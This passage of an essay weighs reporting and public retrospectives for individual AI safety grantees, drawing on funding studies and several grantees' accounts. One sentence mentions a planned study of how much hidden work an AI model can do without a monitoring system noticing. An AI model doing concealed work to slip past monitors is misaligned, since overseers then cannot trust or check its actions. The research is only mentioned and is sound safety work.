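The concern about power is stronger for individuals, however. A charity that disappoints one funder usually has others, but a researcher may depend on a single grant to pay rent. This makes it harder for the researcher to admit that a project has failed, which is often what the funder most needs to know. So the advice to ask only necessary questions seems right for individuals too, even if the advice to rely on an established relationship does not.

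Some funders reject the trust-based approach. *My Organization Nixed Trust-Based Philanthropy. Here's What We Discovered*, in the Chronicle of Philanthropy, describes a funder that gives one-year grants, verifies each nonprofit's results every quarter and renews the grant if the nonprofit meets its numerical goals. Its average grantee has received money for more than seven years in a row, so close measurement can coexist with a long relationship. But this approach requires results that can be counted every three months, and exploratory research often has none.

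### The pull towards safe projects

In 1980, Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third. Within four years he had strong evidence that it could work, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the resulting work. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) quotes his view that the funding would have ended abruptly if he had not produced good data in time.

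Most people would have had good reason to follow the reviewers' advice. A researcher might have to choose between two six-month projects. One has a 90 per cent chance of producing a solid paper with a value of 1. The other has a 10 per cent chance of producing something with a value of 20, and will otherwise leave nothing to show. The risky project is worth more than twice as much on average (2 against 0.9). But if the funder renews only grants with visible results, a researcher who chooses the risky project has a 10 per cent chance of being paid next year instead of 90 per cent.

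Reporting creates a bias towards legible work, meaning work whose results an outsider can easily find and judge. Short grants strengthen this bias, because six months may be enough to finish a replication or a survey of existing research but not a new theory. Outside critics also strengthen it when they count researchers without published papers as disappointments, as *Review of Past Grants* did.

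The bias comes from how funders use reports more than from writing them. A researcher could safely report that an idea had failed, and explain why, if the funder counted a well-run but unsuccessful project in their favour. First-time grantees have little reason to assume that funders will do this.

The best evidence on how such incentives affect scientists comes from the same study by Azoulay and colleagues, which compared two ways of funding biomedical research. The standard NIH grant typically lasts three years, pays for a defined project and is hard to renew after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private research organisation, typically appoints scientists for five years and lets them change direction. Its first review is lenient, and anyone the institute drops gets two more years of funding while they seek other support. The institute ended about 16 per cent of appointments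 at the first review and 28 per cent of the rest at the second. Scientists' recent publications helped predict who passed the second review but not the first.

The study compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who still needed grants from elsewhere, especially the NIH. Removing people with no close match in the other group left 69 Hughes scientists and 348 prizewinners. The researchers gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled the Hughes scientists, then compared how each group's output changed over time.

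| Outcome | Estimated effect of a Hughes appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers in the top 5% by citations | 55% more |
| Papers in the top 1% by citations | 97% more |
| "Flops", cited less than the scientist's least-cited earlier paper | 35% more |

The institute's scientists had more flops as well as more successes, which suggests that they were taking bigger risks. If the institute had simply picked better scientists, they should have had fewer flops. The difference in output took four to five years to appear, so an early review would have missed it.

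These results don't isolate the effect of reporting. Hughes scientists had more money, longer funding, more freedom, better feedback and more support if they lost their place. Azoulay and colleagues note that the Hughes scientists produced no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. The selection panel may also have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. Everyone in the study was already an outstanding scientist, so the results may not apply to someone trying research for the first time.

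The Hughes scientists also had to pass a review to keep their appointments. They submitted their five best papers and a research plan, then defended their work before a panel of eminent scientists. The study gives funders a reason to be patient about early failure, but it can't show whether a four-hour report would do any harm. For AI safety grants, the renewal decision after six months probably influences what people choose to work on more than a report does.

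### Counting the hits

Under hits-based giving, where a few large successes make up for many failures, a high success rate can be a bad sign. One reader of Sempere's review thought the LTFF's results were so positive that the fund might not be taking enough risk.

That reader could be right. Ten grants with a 90 per cent chance each of producing $50,000 of value are worth $450,000 on average. Ten with a 10 per cent chance each of producing $2 million are worth $2 million, even though on average nine of them will fail.

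Sempere replied that a low success rate is encouraging only if the safe grants available to the fund are worth much less than its average long shot, and if success is all or nothing. If projects instead succeed by degrees, repeated failures should make the fund less optimistic about the next project.

A commenter on *Review of Past Grants* was happy for only one grant in five or ten to succeed, provided the successes were enormous, but wanted to know whether the fund was actually getting any. Finding out takes many grants. If each grant has a 10 per cent chance of success, ten grants will produce no successes about 35 per cent of the time, so a fund with good judgement and bad luck can look just like one with bad judgement. The chance of having no successes doesn't fall below 1 per cent until the fund has made 44 grants.

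It can also take years to recognise a hit. Wellcome, a large funder of health research, allows for this by asking for progress reports every year, at the end of the grant, and again two and five years later. According to Wellcome's *How to report grant progress*, the form keeps earlier answers so researchers don't have to re-enter them.

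## Should grantees publish a retrospective?

Other researchers can learn from a public retrospective, but not from a report that only the funder sees. Manifund requires a short public final report, but otherwise publishing is voluntary for most individual grantees. Some post much more detailed retrospectives on LessWrong or the EA Forum. Others leave almost no public record, including six of the 23 in Sempere's review.

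Even grantees who often write in public may need prompting to publish a retrospective. Abram Demski, who studies the theory of AI safety, published a post every day in November 2025. But when he posted an update in January 2026 on a year of funded work, he said he wrote it mainly because Manifund had nudged him.

Demski had run a project with four mentees at AI Safety Camp. Two of them co-authored a paper on when an agent can trust its own future self-modifications, and he wrote a follow-up that he considered an incremental improvement. He had also hoped to publish recordings of the group's meetings as a guide to his research, but only two were online when he posted. He disliked listening to himself talk, which made it hard to edit the videos or check other people's edits. Anyone planning something similar could hire an editor who can publish without them, or accept rough recordings from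 the start. Demski used the update to open fundraising for 2027 but gave no figures for his spending.

### What other grantees have written

Sean Peters, a software engineer in Australia, received $32,000 to spend three months moving into AI safety research. He planned to measure how much hidden work an AI model could do during an ordinary task without a monitoring system noticing. His proposal listed several goals, including a small set of test tasks, as examples rather than commitments.

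In his 2026 final report on Manifund, Peters wrote that the early work on attacks and monitors led to no finished product. He instead published a study of the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete, with ten security professionals as the human comparison, and founded a non-profit research group called Lyptus Research. He put the cost of the study at about $70,000 across two grants, although the rounded items he listed add up to $75,000. The report shows donors that the plan changed and roughly where the money went, but it doesn't explain why he didn't finish the original project. A few sentences on that would have helped a researcher considering the same project more than the cost breakdown.

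Jay Bailey wrote *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant* mainly for future applicants. It describes how he used LTFF money to learn machine learning after three and a half years as a software engineer. He had planned about 25 hours of focused work a week and managed about 20. Partway through, he switched from reinforcement learning to the architecture behind language models, a change he thought helped him win a place on SERI MATS, a research training programme. He also found he could start programming neural networks without first finishing a linear algebra course.

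Bailey published his whole application, including the amount, because he had agonised for days over how much to request. He had offered the fund a choice of 50, 75 or 100 per cent of his salary as a contractor, and it chose 75. In a later post he was more critical of his time at SERI MATS than in the first. His goal had been to get in, he wrote, when he should have aimed to do good research in a particular subfield.

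The frankest account of failure is an older post, *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020). In it, a researcher who posts as rmoehn described his four-year attempt to enter the field, including nine months of funding from Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher. His results did not persuade Christiano to continue the funding, and two funds, including the LTFF, turned him down. He thought his biggest mistake had been trying to produce results and get hired before he had learned enough machine learning. Nine months later he revised this view, adding that starting with projects might have been fine if he had kept to one area, so that each built on the last.

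Michaël Trazzi's retrospective on his documentary about SB 1047, a California AI bill, is the most useful for planning a budget. He expected the film to take six weeks and $55,000, but it took 27 weeks and $157,000, about $14,000 more than he raised. He rushed a first cut for a conference, using software he later abandoned, and hired people in stages as money arrived. The film drew about 20,000 views on YouTube. Next time, he would find a distributor first and start with the full team, which he thought would have saved two months.

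Trazzi later used this experience to review the budget of someone else's AI documentary on Manifund. The project was seeking $327,500, and Trazzi questioned its plan to spend about 27 per cent of that on licensed and stock footage.

### Who benefits from publication?

There is some evidence that other people use these posts. In a comment on *I'm leaving AI alignment*, a master's student wrote that it had encouraged them to settle on a research area faster. Another newcomer decided to take more time before trying to enter the field properly. These were only intentions, so they don't show that the advice worked. When rmoehn republished the post on his own site, he called it his most popular LessWrong article.

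Accounts of failure also correct a skewed impression of the field. Bailey pointed out that people mostly see impressive research, because that is what gets shared, and mistake it for the average. He wanted people whose plans had gone wrong to be able to compare their situation with his and judge whether to continue.

A grantee's retrospective gives donors information that the fund doesn't control. This became more valuable when EA Funds made public reports on its grants optional. Several donors objected, and one feared that money would disappear into "mysterious black holes". Staff replied that most grantees still allowed publication, that trustees oversaw large grants, and that people who didn't trust the managers' judgement could give elsewhere. Donors can check a retrospective for themselves, although a grantee who hopes for a renewal isn't neutral either.

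People without connections may gain the most from publishing a retrospective. In a 2019 EA Forum discussion of LTFF grants, one commenter noticed that most of the independent AI safety researchers in the two latest rounds had little or no online presence, and would have preferred to fund people who wrote interesting posts on LessWrong.

One of the people they named as deserving money objected more strongly to funding research that nobody writes up. This person wrote that they would love to do private research without the hard work of explaining it, but if everyone did that, nobody could build on anyone else's ideas. They made an exception for organisations that had earned trust with earlier work and explained their secrecy. They were also about to apply to the LTFF, with public posts but no references because they knew few people in the field.

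A fund manager replied that he too was most excited about people who took part in online discussion, but that few of them had applied. Some grantees had come through a colleague's networking. Another participant said that most alignment researchers rarely or never posted on LessWrong, and that people at private research retreats were better on average than those who posted.

These replies are a good reason not to treat silence as a sign of incompetence. But they don't answer the complaint about shared progress, because a result discussed at a retreat helps only those who attend. The first commenter could not get into some workshops and found others too expensive to travel to. A retrospective would partly solve this. Writing up an idea carefully as a paper can take weeks, but in an afternoon a researcher could probably list what they tried and where each attempt got stuck.

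### Shame, privacy and salesmanship

Sempere decided against publishing most of his verdicts on LTFF grantees because doing so might harm the grantees. Researchers who had produced nothing might already feel bad, and a negative public review could make them feel worse and lead others to treat them poorly. He thought most had taken risky bets that were worth taking, even if they failed. His judgements were also speculative, and a mistaken one could do disproportionate harm to the grantee.

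He recognised that secrecy had a downside and asked forum users how they would weigh it. One 2019 grantee volunteered to have their evaluation published. A colleague who had read the private version found few surprises in it and thought regular forum readers could guess most of the verdicts. If so, withholding the verdicts mainly disadvantaged outsiders.

Grantees who write about their own projects are better placed than the subjects of someone else's review, because they know the facts and choose the words. But an employer who searches for their name may still find the post. rmoehn's retrospective did him no obvious harm, and he soon found a software job he valued. His experience is only mildly reassuring, because people who suffered for their candour would be less likely to write about it.

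Some grantees don't want anyone to know they received a grant. EA Funds changed its policy after several people said the prospect of a public report had stopped them applying. A fund manager sympathised with applicants who worried about future jobs or needed money for mental health support. Another manager later mentioned people early in their careers who were unsure whether they wanted a public link to effective altruism.

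These concerns are common enough to matter. The 52 grantees who stayed out of the LTFF's 2022–23 payout report received about $27,000 each on average. A reader who sorted the LTFF's anonymous grants by size found that most were for $30,000 or less. Requiring every grantee to publish would have forced these people to choose between privacy and funding. Only a small minority of privacy requests concerned research that could be dangerous if it spread, where even a list of failed approaches might reveal too much.

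Publication also tempts grantees to promote their work. Trazzi received about $4,500 from Manifund and a private donor towards a $13,500 video on a hunger strike directed at Google DeepMind. His final report described the main impact as a statement by Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, who said about two weeks after the release that he would pause if everyone else did. Trazzi had heard from friends at DeepMind who had seen the video, and he assumed it had put pressure on Hassabis or prompted a journalist's question. It may have, but the strike might have had the same effect without the video. The video's 87,000 views are a much more certain result.

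The most candid writers often have little to lose. rmoehn had given up on being funded by the time he posted. The founder of Coordinal Research, a start-up that tried to automate safety research, was winding it down in 2026 when he admitted that he had built the product for himself and shown it to almost nobody. In *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, BorisTheBrave (2025) described negative results from a sabbatical, but even he covered only the failures he thought were still informative.

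*Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub* is a partial exception, because it ends with a request for money. Its author admitted failing at two of the hub's main aims, mentoring newcomers and taking on projects that the community suggested. In a pilot survey meant to interest AI researchers in safety, eight of the 28 who finished it seemed at least fairly interested afterwards and two seemed annoyed. The author thought this was not good enough to justify expanding. The author also mentioned being financially stable, which makes it easier to be this candid.

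### Middle courses

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) uses both a full report to the funder and a short one for the public. Under the rules in NSF's *Prepare & Submit Your Project Outcomes Report*, the lead researcher has 120 days after the award ends to submit a plain-language summary of the results in 200 to 800 words. NSF posts the text as submitted, with a note that it has not endorsed the content. After a 30-day editing period, researchers can't rewrite the summary but can add as many updates as they like. This would suit someone like Bailey whose view of a grant changed.

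Donors could learn what happened from a similar summary by AI safety grantees, and other researchers could find people worth contacting, while sensitive details stayed in the private report. This would not help a grantee who wants to keep the grant itself secret. And since nobody vets the text, a grantee whose project was disappointing could easily fill the few hundred words with valuable lessons instead of saying so.

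An opt-out protects privacy but can distort the public record. Suppose a fund makes 100 grants and half succeed. If 10 per cent of the successful grantees and 40 per cent of the unsuccessful ones opt out, readers will see 45 successes and 30 failures, and conclude that 60 per cent of the grants worked. The fund could correct this by publishing combined results for the private grants. A reader made a similar suggestion to EA Funds, proposing that it publish spending totals for categories such as mental health support. A manager liked the idea but wanted grantees to be able to opt out of even broad categories.

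Removing a grantee's name may not be enough to hide their identity. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* payout report gives the university and supervisor of one anonymous PhD student, which would leave few candidates. The fund showed entries to grantees before publication, so the student had a chance to object. A fund manager later said that even the anonymous write-ups had probably been more detailed than people would like.

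Another proposal was to let donors restrict their gifts to grants with public reports. This might make them more comfortable, but nobody would learn more about the grants' results, and other donors' money could cover the private grants. One fund manager calculated that the restriction would start to matter if a tenth of spending were private and four-fifths of donations were restricted, because half of the remaining donors' money would then go to private grants.

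Delaying a retrospective helps when results take time or a failure is still painful, but in *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, grantees with older grants were less likely to reply. A delayed post also comes too late to help a researcher about to repeat the same mistake. Peters's proposal included weekly reports to a small mailing list of readers willing to give candid feedback. This would let him share problems sooner and avoid public judgment, but only people he already knew of would benefit.

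The self-assessment form with random audits would work best for counting results, and the fund could publish only totals. For the LTFF's 263 grants in the year to March 2023, auditing a tenth would mean about 26 checks, or 52 hours at two hours each. If a fifth of grantees had exaggerated, auditors would find about five of them on average, with only a 0.3 per cent chance of finding none. The fund could then adjust its totals for exaggeration. But an auditor can confirm that a paper exists much more easily than that it is good, and another researcher couldn't learn from a rating out of ten which experiment to avoid.

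Paying for the writing removes the objection that publishing is unpaid work. At the earlier figure of $40 an hour, five hours would add $200 to a $40,000 grant. The fund should pay the same for a failure as for a success. In 2021, the head of EA Funds suggested paying $2,000 for any outside evaluation that earned more than 120 points from forum voters, whatever it concluded. He worried about encouraging people to write what the fund wanted to hear. For grantees' own retrospectives, a prize based on votes would further encourage self-promotion and reward popular subjects over obscure ones. A flat fee avoids both problems, but $200 is unlikely to persuade someone who is ashamed of the result or afraid of losing the next grant.
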